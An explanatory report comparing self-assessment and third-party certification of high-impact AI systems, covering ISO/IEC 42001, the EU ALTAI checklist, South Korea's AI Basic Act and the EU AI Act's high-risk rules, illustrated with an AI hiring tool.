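# Company self-assessment and compulsory certification for high-impact AI systems

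## What self-assessment and certification mean for AI

Self-assessment and certification are two ways of showing that an AI system meets a set of requirements. In self-assessment, the company that makes or uses the system checks it against stated criteria. In certification, an independent body checks it and puts the result in writing. Both are used by governments to oversee high-impact AI systems, meaning systems whose errors or misuse could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. Governments disagree about which to ask for and whether to require either by law.

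A hiring tool, for example, reads job applications, scores them and passes the best-scoring ones to a recruiter. The company that develops and supplies the tool is the provider, and the employer that uses it is the deployer. If the tool marks down women who have taken a career break, a large employer may turn away thousands of applicants who never learn why. Somebody should check for that kind of fault. Either the company itself or an outside body could do the check, which could be compulsory or voluntary.

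Whether a company assesses its own AI system or has it certified is a separate choice from whether the law requires the assessment, so there are four combinations. It is easy to confuse the two choices by assuming that self-assessment is optional and certification is required by law.

- Voluntary self-assessment: a provider works through a published checklist, such as the one an EU expert group issued in 2020.
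- Compulsory self-assessment: the EU's AI Act of 2024 provides for companies to check certain "high-risk" systems themselves and declare that they comply.
- Voluntary certification: a provider pays an outside certifier to confirm that it follows ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.
- Compulsory certification: for some high-risk systems, the AI Act requires approval from a notified body, an assessor that an EU member state has designated.

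Kuch and Kirmes compare the two EU procedures in *AI Certification*. A high-risk system must meet the same requirements under either procedure, and only the checker changes, which shows that the choice of requirements can be separated from the choice of who checks them.

### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. Its widest term is conformity assessment, which covers any procedure, internal or external, for showing that something meets its requirements. Kuch and Kirmes, who work for Germany's national accreditation body, sort these procedures by who carries them out. A provider that tests its own hiring tool performs a first-party assessment, the formal name for self-assessment. An employer that tests the tool before buying it performs a second-party assessment, since it has an interest in the tool as a customer. If a body independent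 of both tests the tool, it performs a third-party assessment.

ISO defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, so a company that advertises an "ISO certificate" got it from another organisation. Accreditation is official recognition that an assessor, such as a certification body, is competent and impartial. National bodies such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service and the Standards Council of Canada grant it.

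Sources differ on how optional accreditation is. Kuch and Kirmes reserve the word "certification" for accredited bodies. Under ISO's guidance, *How to become a certification body*, each certifier decides whether to seek accreditation. Two companies can therefore hold certificates against the same standard even if nobody has ever examined one of the certifiers, so a careful buyer will ask whether the certifier is accredited.

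An auditor gathers evidence by reading records, interviewing staff and perhaps running tests, then reports the findings. A company can audit itself or hire an outside auditor, and the report need not give a pass or a fail. Certifiers usually audit before they certify, but many audits don't lead to a certificate.

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. A certificate doesn't grant permission by itself, but lawmakers can make an activity unlawful without one. Where the AI Act requires assessment by a notified body, the provider may put the CE mark (the EU's sign that a product complies with its rules) on the system only after a positive assessment, so the certificate works much like a licence.

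### Certifying a company and certifying its product

When an AI company announces that it is certified, the standard is often ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO/IEC (2023) describe as a structured way to manage the risks and opportunities of AI. It covers an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which the organisation runs its work. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), sets rules for the certifiers and bars them from selling AI consulting to the companies they certify. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) reproduces this ban for certifiers in India.

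An auditor who visits the maker of the hiring tool under ISO/IEC 42001 checks how the company works, including whether someone is responsible for AI risk and whether the company has and follows a routine for testing new versions. A product certifier would examine the tool itself. According to Kuch and Kirmes, that involves inspecting or testing the training data, testing the model, checking the software and hardware around it, then certifying the whole and keeping it under surveillance afterwards. An employer can learn from the management certificate that the provider has a process for catching bias, but not whether the current version of the tool treats men and women alike. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* makes the same distinction between the standard, which concerns organisational practice, and the AI Act, which targets individual systems.

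Kuch and Kirmes, writing before ISO/IEC 42006 appeared, gave a practical reason for settling for the weaker kind of information. Nobody has agreed on an objective measure of bias in a dataset, or on the threshold at which a model counts as robust. They thought assessors would have to assess neural networks indirectly, because the networks are hard to interpret and their behaviour is hard to predict. They called management-system certificates "the only trust anchor available".

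They also argued that the procedures for certifying AI are largely in place. This is true, but it understates the gap, because the procedures lack thresholds. An assessor can confirm that the provider ran a bias test but not that the tool passed, because nobody has defined a pass. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) makes the related complaint that the early AI standards concentrate on how organisations make decisions and give little direction about the aim, whether that is safety, efficiency or profit. It argues that governments should settle the aim first, because standards committees are the wrong place to decide what a society values.

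### A self-assessment list in practice

The EU checklist is a good specimen of self-assessment, since it is public, detailed and entirely without legal force. The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018, with 52 members from universities, industry and politics. The group tried out a draft on more than 350 stakeholders and in July 2020 published *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). It groups its questions under seven requirements:

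1. human agency: people can oversee the system and overrule it
2. robustness: it works reliably, fails safely and withstands attack
3. privacy, including the quality and handling of data
4. transparency: people can trace and understand its decisions
5. fairness: it avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities
6. the well-being of society and the environment
7. accountability: auditors can examine it, and people it harms can seek redress

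The maker of the hiring tool would find the most awkward questions under the fifth heading. One reads: "Did you test for specific target groups or problematic use cases?" Others concern whether the company consulted the affected communities about the right definition of fairness, and whether it measures fairness with numbers. Under human agency, the company must consider whether users will rely too heavily on the tool, a real danger when a recruiter has 900 applications and one afternoon to review them. Under accountability, it must consider whether independent third parties could audit the system.

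Suppose a company truthfully answers no to the testing question. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023) write in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* that the web version of the list produces a spider diagram with one axis for each requirement and recommends steps to address weak spots. The company does not have to follow the recommendations or show the diagram to a regulator, a customer or an applicant, and it may go on selling the tool. The expert group also disclaims any guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements.

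Radclyffe and colleagues still thought the list was a large step forward. Companies had previously had mostly principles to guide them, and the list gave them an inexpensive way to start turning those principles into procedures. They object mainly to the scoring. The tool does not show how much each question counts. It also does not adjust for stakes, so software that allocates airline seats faces the same standard as software that flies the aircraft. The expert group advises companies to complete a separate fundamental rights assessment first, but failing or skipping it does not change a company's score. Companies also assess themselves, which goes against normal auditing practice.

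The web tool can also fail to give recommendations. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* describes a team that used it on an industrial AI system. The team got lower scores for human agency and societal well-being, but no recommendations on either. This is only one case, but it suggests that even a willing company may not learn what to fix.

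Self-assessment gives a conscientious provider a fairly useful list of things to do. But a provider that answers carelessly or lies can still get a good-looking diagram, and outsiders cannot distinguish it from one based on careful, honest answers.

### Why outsiders might want a certificate

That last difficulty is the basis of the economic case for certification. In *AI Certification* (not the Kuch and Kirmes paper of the same title), Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) start from the fact that a company knows more about its system than outsiders can find out. An employer buying a hiring tool has to pick a good provider, which they call the selection problem, and then make sure the provider keeps its promises, which they call the monitoring problem. Both are hard when the product is opaque and the buyer lacks the data and expertise to examine it.

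Some qualities of an AI system, such as fairness, become apparent only over many observations. Economists call these credence attributes. A rejected job applicant can infer almost nothing from a single rejection, and an employer may see a few hundred, perhaps still too few to reveal a modest bias. A certifier could pool results from many employers. Other facts, such as whether the provider tested the tool seriously before release, stay hidden however long an outsider watches. Cihon and colleagues call these Potemkin attributes, after the legendary sham villages, and only someone with access to inside information from the company can establish them.

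If buyers cannot tell a careful provider from a careless one, they have no reason to pay the careful one more, so the careful provider cannot recover what it spends on testing. A credible certification mark lets the careful provider get credit for its work. A careless provider must either go without the mark or risk exposure by trying to get it.

Certification has to be credible to work, and Cihon and colleagues describe two ways a scheme can fall short. First, companies may obtain the certificate without meeting the criteria. To prevent this, Cihon and colleagues recommend repeated checks, assessors who collect their own evidence instead of reading what the applicant sends, and real consequences for failing. Second, companies may meet criteria that are the wrong ones. A scheme that tested the hiring tool for bias by sex but ignored disability could be accurate and still leave disabled applicants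 no better off.

A review of seven certification programmes, which also drew on three interviews, rates self-certification (a company's own declaration) poorly for accuracy because of the conflict of interest. According to the review, liability after the fact can help but is a bad safeguard where the first accident might be a catastrophe. The review favours third-party certification of AI systems, but how strongly is unclear, because its summary table rates the accuracy of that approach "high" and its text rates it "medium". These ratings are judgements, and the firmer evidence comes from outside AI. Studies of ISO 14001, a management standard for environmental performance, found that certified companies tended to have the practices in question, and that those practices were associated with better results. That is a correlation, and well-run companies may simply be more likely to apply.

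A voluntary mark also depends on demand for it. Malta opened a voluntary certification programme for AI systems in summer 2020, backed by a dedicated regulator, but no one had applied when Cihon and colleagues wrote the following year. In 2024, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's group still listed weak market demand among the main obstacles. The hiring tool suggests one reason. The employer chooses the tool, but its mistakes harm the applicant. A mark that informs buyers will protect applicants only so far as buyers care about them, which is much of the case for making a check compulsory.

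### How often rules call for an outside check

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of nineteen countries and the European Union. It excludes the United States and China because it covers only jurisdictions that host no developer of the most capable models. Up to 30 July 2026, it counts 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it, in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Ninety provide for self-assessment, and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions are counted in both groups because they offer a choice.

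Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law, so at least 84 of the 90 self-assessment provisions are guidance, strategy or unpassed bills. The most common arrangement in this sample is therefore the lightest of the four combinations, self-assessment that no law in force requires. Where governments use outside assessors, they have mostly borrowed them from financial supervision or data protection. Most of the provisions also don't define what would count as passing, a gap that Kuch and Kirmes found in the technical standards too. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) similarly found that most of the 24 countries it examined were better prepared in institutions than in evaluation, verification and compliance.

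Schwab and colleagues counted only instruments relevant to general-purpose AI, the broad models that can serve many different tasks, and left out rules written for AI in general or for one narrow use. This limits what the count can show about the hiring tool, since laws on hiring, credit or medical software might have quite a different mix. The researchers chose their jurisdictions deliberately, not at random, and warn against generalising from them. They also counted each section of a document as one provision, so a long guideline can outweigh a short statute.

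## South Korea: company ethics committees, optional certification and a legal class of high-impact AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to assess for themselves whether an AI system is high-impact before they offer it, and gives them further duties if it is. According to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the National Assembly merged 19 bills into the Act and passed it on 26 December 2024. The Act mainly promotes industry. Lee's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate that 80 to 90 per cent of it is promotional.

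Four articles of South Korea's AI Basic Act concern who checks an AI system. Article 27 covers ethics principles, Article 28 the ethics committees that companies set up for themselves, Article 30 certification, and Article 33 the check on whether a system is high-impact. Of these, only Article 33 puts an enforceable duty on companies.

### Ethics principles and company committees

The government published the principles seven months after the Act took effect. 관계부처 합동's *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), a joint statement by the Korean ministries, names three values (human dignity, the common good and sustainability) and seven principles: human-centredness, privacy, fairness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. Most of them resemble items in the EU expert group's checklist. The ministries call the principles a voluntary norm without legal force and warn against reading the explanatory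 notes as new obligations. They also promise a self-checklist.

Under the reliability principle, a company should decide what minimum performance its system needs for its purpose and keep the system above that level. According to the notes, an error rate that is tolerable in a convenience feature may be intolerable where rights or safety are at stake. This is sensible advice, but it lets the maker of a hiring tool set the standard and judge whether its own tool meets it. Where two principles conflict, the ministries decline to rank them and ask the people involved to find a balance.

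The Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), which administers the Act, lists Article 28 in English as "Establishment of private-sector self-regulatory AI ethics committees". CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, describes the law as encouraging such committees. These committees are a form of self-assessment because the company sets them up. A good one may well stop a bad product, but a rejected job applicant has little more reason to trust its verdict than the company's own.

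A committee can also review only the systems it knows about. 이 (2026), in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, a lawyer's column of advice for companies, observes that firms preparing for the Act tend to think of a grand ethics committee first. The column recommends starting instead with an inventory of every AI tool in the company, including those that staff have adopted without telling anybody.

### Whether certification is compulsory

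Accounts of Article 30 conflict on whether certification is compulsory. The OECD describes certification under the Act as voluntary. A CoinGeek press article, *South Korea AI Act comes into force with safety measures*, says the Act requires companies to obtain verification and certification before they provide high-impact AI. If that were right, a certificate in South Korea would work much like a licence.

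The statute's headings fit the OECD's account better. Article 30 is headed "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", while the headings of Articles 31 and 32, on transparency and safety, both begin with "Obligation to". The Korean headings make the same distinction. In the bilingual text from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI), the heading of Article 30 contains the word for support (지원) and that of Article 31 the word for obligation (의무).

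A heading is weaker evidence than an operative clause, but two other sources support the same reading. When the Assembly passed the bill, The Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed* described a basis for the government to support certification led by the private sector. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), by a Korean law firm that took part in discussions of the Act, lists the main duties and the sanction for each, and certification is not among them. The maker of a hiring tool can therefore sell it without certification, and the press account that says otherwise is wrong.

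### The two-step test

The Act borrows the term "high-impact AI" from a Canadian bill that has since lapsed, according to Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*. In CSET's translation, the term covers AI systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that someone uses in one of these areas:

- energy supply
- the production of drinking water
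- healthcare provision
- medical devices, including digital ones
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations or arrests
- judgements with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments
- the main operations of transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as who qualifies for a service
- the assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary school

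The government can add further areas by presidential decree. The EU keeps a comparable list of high-risk uses.

A company applies the test in two steps. It first asks whether the AI works in a listed area, which depends on how the AI is used, whatever the company's industry. 이 (2026), in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, a lawyer's column on the new term, gives the example of a car-parts maker that falls under hiring because it screens job applicants with AI. The company then judges whether the AI's effect is significant. According to the column, the ministry's guidelines consider the risk's reach, severity and frequency, the consequences of a malfunction, and how much a person actually intervenes.

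Eichen, who analysed the Act for the privacy association IAPP, thinks the statute suggests that all AI in a listed area is high-impact and that the guidelines introduced the second step. The definition in CSET's translation already contains both conditions, so the guidelines seem to elaborate on the Act rather than depart from it. They treat each sector separately. A medical device's status depends on its class under a separate law on digital medical products. For decisions about individuals, a company considers whether life or safety is at issue, whether the decision significantly changes someone's rights and whether the person could recover from the harm.

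In most sectors, though not for medical devices, human review affects whether an AI system counts as high-impact. According to Eichen, a system is generally not high-impact if someone with proper authority examines the substance of its output and makes the final decision. It is more likely to be high-impact if the reviewer just signs off on the output. For hiring, the column *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* contrasts a program that corrects typing errors in CVs with one that scores and ranks applicants, which in effect picks the people to reject. An employer that copies the ranking cannot avoid that classification by naming a human approver. A screen with only an "approve" button may be evidence that the review was a formality.

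The rule is reasonable, but it means the same ranking software could be high-impact at a company whose recruiter is too rushed to check the rankings and not at one whose recruiter rereads every CV. A developer that sells to both may not know which customer's use is high-impact. The company with the rushed recruiter also makes the first judgement about whether its own review is genuine, and it avoids a good deal of work if it decides that it is.

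The limits of the list are also unclear. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports that at a seminar in November 2026 Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, asked whether loan assessment includes insurance pricing or automated investing, and whether hiring includes other personnel decisions. The column on the new term interprets the list broadly, saying the words "such as" could bring in promotions and insurance underwriting. A bill from eleven members of the Assembly would explicitly add AI that significantly affects the placement of workers, the allocation of tasks and personnel management. It was one of nine amendment bills that members introduced between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*.

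### Asking the ministry

Article 33 requires a company to run this test before it provides an AI system or a product that uses one. A company that concludes its system is not high-impact should record its reasons, since otherwise it cannot prove that it did the review.

If the company is unsure, it can ask the ministry to confirm the system's status. The ministry opened an online desk for these requests when the Act took effect, and in its notice it tells companies to review the system themselves first and apply only if they still need confirmation. The applicant submits an outline of the product and its training data. According to the lawyer's column, a reply takes a considerable time, which the ministry can extend, so companies should allow for the wait in their launch schedules. A separate support desk gives free advice but does not decide whether a system is high-impact.

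Eichen describes the ministry's answer as administrative guidance that does not bind a court, so a company with a favourable answer could still lose a lawsuit. Confirmation also differs from certification, because the ministry decides only which duties apply to the hiring tool and does not test the tool itself.

*AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the support desk had received 461 online queries by September 2026. The largest group, 212, concerned the transparency rules, such as how to label AI-generated content. Another 117, about a quarter of the total, were about whether a system was high-impact. Queries are only a rough measure of confusion, because one company can send several and a company that misreads the high-impact test without realising it may send none.

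Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University quoted in the same article, argues that the criteria belong in a statute or binding regulation because people can reasonably differ over what counts as a "significant" effect. The ministry has chosen to revise its guidelines instead. It aims to finish in January 2027 and publish by the middle of that year, according to 서울신문's *AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). Clearer guidelines would help companies plan, but they would not provide the legal certainty Seon wants.

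### What a high-impact company has to do

The Act divides the duties between two kinds of company. A developer makes AI and provides it, much like a provider in the sense used so far. An "AI-using business operator" takes AI from a developer and offers customers a product or service with it. That is narrower than a deployer, since an organisation that only uses AI internally may not qualify. Eichen sets out the duties of each, drawing on the decree and the guidelines:

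| Duty | Developer | Business using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks | Identify and treat risks from design, data, training and testing | Identify and treat risks in actual use, and update them from incidents and complaints |
| Explain results | Document how the system works, its limits and its training data | Publish a procedure by which users can get an explanation |
| Protect users | Build in security, error detection and an emergency stop, and test varied scenarios | Test in the real setting, handle complaints and objections, and arrange redress |
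| Keep people in charge | Design the criteria and tools for human intervention | Keep the ability to pause, restart or disable the system |
| Keep records | Document all these measures and keep the file for five years | The same |

A business that has not materially changed the system may use the developer's measures for the first three duties, though it has to adapt them to its own setting. It remains responsible for human supervision and records. If it fundamentally changes the system, it also becomes a developer. Under the guidelines, a company that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact hiring tool would count as the tool's developer.

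Both kinds of company must appoint someone independent of the development team to oversee risk, though that person still works for the company. The ministry can demand the records, while the public gets a summary on the company's website, with any trade secrets removed. An applicant can learn from the summary that the company has a risk plan and whom to contact, but not whether the plan works. Lee reports that critics of the Act similarly complain that it focuses on process and does little to address whether the resulting systems are safe.

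The Act also provides for an impact assessment, in which the company works out whose rights the system may affect, how badly, and what it will do about it. Eichen describes this as a duty to make an effort, while Shin & Kim describe it as optional. A company can reuse documents from comparable exercises, including its work under ISO/IEC 42001, even though that standard concerns the organisation rather than the individual tool.

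A separate article covers frontier AI models. It applies to models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations that also use state-of-the-art technology and could have widespread effects on life, safety or rights. The developer must have a group independent of its development, business and marketing teams assess the risks, though the group can be part of the company. Within three months of establishing that the model qualifies, the developer must send the ministry documentation, including the assessment results, without waiting for a request. It must also report a serious incident within 24 hours.

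### When a bank "provides" only the loan

At the November seminar, Kang raised the case of a bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications. Loan assessment is on the list, and a refusal can change an applicant's life. But the Act regulates companies that "provide" AI or products based on it, and the bank could argue that it provides loans and only uses the AI internally. On that reading, the bank is neither a developer nor an AI-using business, and it might not even have to tell applicants that AI screened them, which would make it harder for them to challenge the result. Kang claimed only that the wording leaves room for this argument, not that banks are exempt, and said lawmakers should remove the ambiguity.

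The bank's side has some support, because the duty to notify people has an exception for AI that a company uses solely for its internal business. But Eichen reads the duty as covering a company that uses a high-impact system to provide a service, and a loan is a service. Shin & Kim also give the example of a company that develops generative AI and provides loan screening, and class it as both developer and deployer. The stricter reading seems better, because it would be odd to put loan assessments on the list and then leave out the banks that make them.

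The bank is the first to judge whether the Act applies to it. If it concludes that the Act doesn't apply, it has no reason to run the two-step test or keep records, so the ministry may later find nothing to examine. An employer that builds its own hiring tool could also argue that the Act doesn't apply to it.

Park sees a broader cause in how the ministry wrote the detailed rules. According to Park, the Assembly passed a law to protect "affected persons", but the ministry's rules turned it into one that protects "users", a group that includes businesses further down the supply chain. The developer of a hiring tool therefore has to protect the employer, who often controls how the tool works in practice, while the applicant's position is uncertain. The Presidential Council on National AI Strategy has called for amendments to the Act.

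Businesses have the opposite complaint. 박 (2026), in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*, reports that the Federation of Korean Industries proposed 19 changes to the Act in October 2026 and objected that AI for use only inside a company faces the same rules as AI services for customers. This objection is reasonable for a program that summarises internal memos, but much weaker for loan screening, which happens inside the bank and matters mostly to people outside it. A rule based on whom the AI affects would address both complaints better than one based on where it is used.

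### Preference in public purchasing

The government also tries to reward companies that do more than the minimum. According to Shin & Kim, public agencies must give priority consideration to products and services that have undergone an impact assessment. Companies may carry out this assessment themselves, so they can qualify without an outside certificate.

A second incentive arrived on 21 July 2026, when amendments to the Act came into force. They include a scheme for confirming which AI products public buyers should consider first. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes the scheme from the draft decree. The column on AI inventories distinguishes this scheme from the confirmation of high-impact status, which has a confusingly similar name. A vendor whose product is confirmed for public purchasing could still have to work out whether the product is high-impact.

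Priority consideration does not guarantee an order, and it is of little use to a vendor that sells only to private employers. It is unclear how many companies have sought certification, because the support desk's published figures count questions, not certificates. Malta failed to attract applicants early on, so the number may be small.

### Fines and the grace period

The largest fine under the Act is 30 million won, about $20,000. A company risks a fine directly if it fails to tell users that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI. Shin & Kim list a corrective order as the sanction for neglecting the high-impact test or the duties that follow from it. The ministry can fine a company that disobeys such an order, so a company that misclassifies its hiring tool would normally receive an order before a fine.

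For now it would probably get neither. The duties have applied since January 2026, but the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it generally defers investigations and fines. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government summary, mentions exceptions for serious social harm, such as loss of life or violations of human rights. Lawyers disagree about whether the ministry can still issue corrective orders during the grace period. Eichen thinks it can, while Shin & Kim say these orders are suspended too.

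*경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”* (김, 2026) reports that in December 2026, as the first year was ending, the Korea Enterprises Federation asked the government to extend the suspension of fines. The employers' group argued that fines would cause confusion while the detailed criteria were still unsettled. Small companies and start-ups also said they were not ready. Before the Act took effect, 98 per cent of 101 AI start-ups felt unprepared, according to a December 2025 Startup Alliance survey cited by Lee. The survey recorded companies' own assessments, and those that want a delay have some reason to say they are unprepared. Still, start-ups must meet the same requirements as conglomerates with legal departments.

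Lee argues that South Korea should phase in enforcement on a fixed timetable instead of granting an extension. Lee also calls for higher fines, because the current ones are too small to matter to most medium-sized and large companies. The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is 35 million euros. Civil society groups regard the South Korean Act as too weak to protect people even without a further delay.

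The employers are right that fines could begin months before companies have the new criteria if the ministry's revised guidelines slip to the middle of 2027. They are less convincing about the danger, because the fine is small and an order would normally come first. Delay also has a drawback that their request doesn't mention. The Act relies on companies to classify their own systems honestly, and the ministry has little means of checking whether they do while investigations are suspended.

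## The European Union: binding requirements that most companies check themselves

The EU's AI Act sets binding requirements for high-risk AI systems but lets most providers check their own compliance. It requires more of them than South Korea's Act does. A provider must sign a declaration that its system meets the requirements, and a large company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These duties do not apply yet, because in July 2026, days before the first were due to begin, the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

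### The options in 2021

The Act began as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) accompanied the proposal and compared four main ways of regulating AI, plus a variant of the third, with passing no new law. It estimated the highest likely costs across the EU by 2025:

| Option | Who must comply | Cost of complying | Cost of outside checks |
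|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary label | Only providers that join | €0 to €3 billion | None |
| Separate rules for each sector | Providers of the uses that lawmakers pick | No estimate | No estimate |
| Binding rules for high-risk AI | Providers and users of high-risk systems | €100 million to €500 million | About €100 million |
| The same, plus voluntary codes for other AI | As above, plus anyone who joins a code | As above, and up to €3 billion if everyone joins | Slightly above €100 million |
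| Binding rules for all AI | Everyone | About €3 billion | €1 billion to €3 billion |

The Commission rejected the voluntary label because the makers of the riskiest systems would not have to apply for it. Sector rules could fit each use closely, but lawmakers would probably write them only after problems had appeared, and each law might define AI differently. Rules for all AI would protect people most fully, but would put the same burden on harmless systems. The Commission chose the fourth option, binding rules for high-risk AI with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest.

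It also estimated the cost for a single system, assuming an average system costs €170,000 to develop. The provider would spend €2,763 on meeting the requirements for data, €4,390 on those for documentation, and €3,627 on those for information for users. The Commission rounded the total to €10,000 and expected the real figure to be €6,000 to €7,000, because companies already do some of this work. A provider that did not already test its system for accuracy and robustness would spend another €10,733. The deployer would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff time for human oversight.

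An outside check would add €3,000 to €7,500 per system, to pay a notified body for one to two and a half days of reading the documentation. The notified body would also audit the provider's quality management, at €1,000 to €2,000 a day, and return every year. These figures look low next to others in the same document, which puts the average conformity assessment under EU machinery law at €275,000 and the assessment of a laptop at about €25,000. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that Commission staff have since accepted that several of the original compliance costs could be higher.

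Even so, the Commission does not seem to have decided who would do the checking on the basis of cost. It expected 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems to be high-risk. If outside checks on every AI system cost €1 billion to €3 billion, checking only the high-risk ones would cost roughly €50 million to €450 million, compared with about €100 million for the narrower scheme the Commission chose. Any saving would be modest in a market that it thought could reach €65 billion.

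The European Commission gave a different reason: "expertise for auditing is just about to be accumulated". It judged that internal checks, backed by strong enforcement after a product reached the market, were a reasonable solution for a young and fast-changing industry. It treated AI inside products such as lifts differently because outside assessors already checked those products and it did not want to disrupt that arrangement. This is largely why a lift's safety software usually gets an outside check and a hiring tool does not.

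In the Commission's public consultation, 28 per cent of respondents supported third-party assessment for high-risk systems and 21 per cent supported self-assessment before sale. The most popular answer, at 62 per cent, was a combination of checks before and after sale, which left open who should do the check before sale. Businesses preferred self-assessment to an outside check.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

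An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for.

The product route, in Article 6(1), has two conditions. The AI must be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one. Those laws must also require a third-party conformity assessment for the product. The products covered include toys, lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices. Cars and aircraft are listed separately, and most of the Act does not apply to them directly. Instead, their own regulators will write the AI requirements into existing rules.

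The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed this route. A component that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. The amendment also moved machinery to the same part of the list as cars and aircraft.

The second route, in Article 6(2), depends on a list of uses in Annex III of the Act. It covers particular uses in eight areas:

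- biometrics, including emotion recognition
- critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity
- education, including admissions and the marking of exams
- employment, including recruitment, promotion and dismissal
- essential services, such as public benefits, credit scoring, and life and health insurance
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
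- the courts and elections

The Commission started the first version of the list with 132 uses of AI from a draft ISO report and added others from its consultation and from the Parliament. It screened them for how severe the possible harm was, whether it could be reversed, and whether the people affected could avoid the system. It also considered having each provider assess its own system against general criteria, but decided against this because companies would face uncertainty and extra cost to find out whether the law applied to them. South Korean companies make a similar assessment when they judge whether an effect is "significant".

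### Exemptions that providers apply to themselves

The final Act gave some of that judgement back to providers. Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, which it can show by meeting any one of four conditions:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
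4. It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is on the list, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means processing personal data to evaluate things such as people's performance at work or their reliability. A program that converts CVs into a common format could qualify under the first condition, but a hiring tool that scores applicants could not, because scoring them is profiling. The tool remains high-risk even if a recruiter reviews its scores carefully, whereas in South Korea real human review can take the same tool out of the high-impact class.

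The provider decides whether its system is exempt. It must document its reasoning before selling the system, show the document to a national authority on request, and register the system in a public EU database. A provider has a reason to interpret "preparatory" broadly, since an exemption removes nearly all the other duties. An authority that disagrees can order the provider to comply, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. But the authority first has to find the system, which is easiest through the database.

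In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop this registration. Niestadt records objections from civil society groups, the European consumer organisation BEUC, the Standing Committee of European Doctors and the EU's data protection authorities. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body that supported most of the proposal, also objected to leaving the classification solely to the company.

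The final Regulation kept the registration but shortened the form. Providers must still name the condition they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise why they think it applies or list the countries where they sell the system. A rejected applicant could learn from the database that a provider considers its tool "preparatory", but would have to persuade an authority to ask why. The European Parliament and Council called the shorter form more proportionate. It may save a provider only about an hour, because the provider must still write out the full reasoning for its own files.

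### Internal control

Providers of high-risk systems must meet seven groups of requirements, in Articles 9 to 15. These cover risk management, data, technical documentation, automatic record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy together with robustness and cybersecurity. Providers also need a quality management system, with written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their AI.

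Annex VI then describes how a provider checks its own work. For the maker of a hiring tool, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines the tool's technical documentation and judges whether the tool meets each of the seven groups of requirements.
3. It verifies that the way it designed the tool, and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale, match the documentation.
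4. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, and puts the CE mark on the tool.
5. It registers the tool in the EU database and starts selling it.

No outsider sees the file unless an authority asks for it. The second step is the difficult one, because the Act requires the provider to look for biases in its data that could lead to discrimination and to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but sets no figure for either. If the tool recommends 30 per cent of male applicants and 26 per cent of equally qualified women, the provider has to decide whether that gap is acceptable, and would have to pay to retrain the model if it is not.

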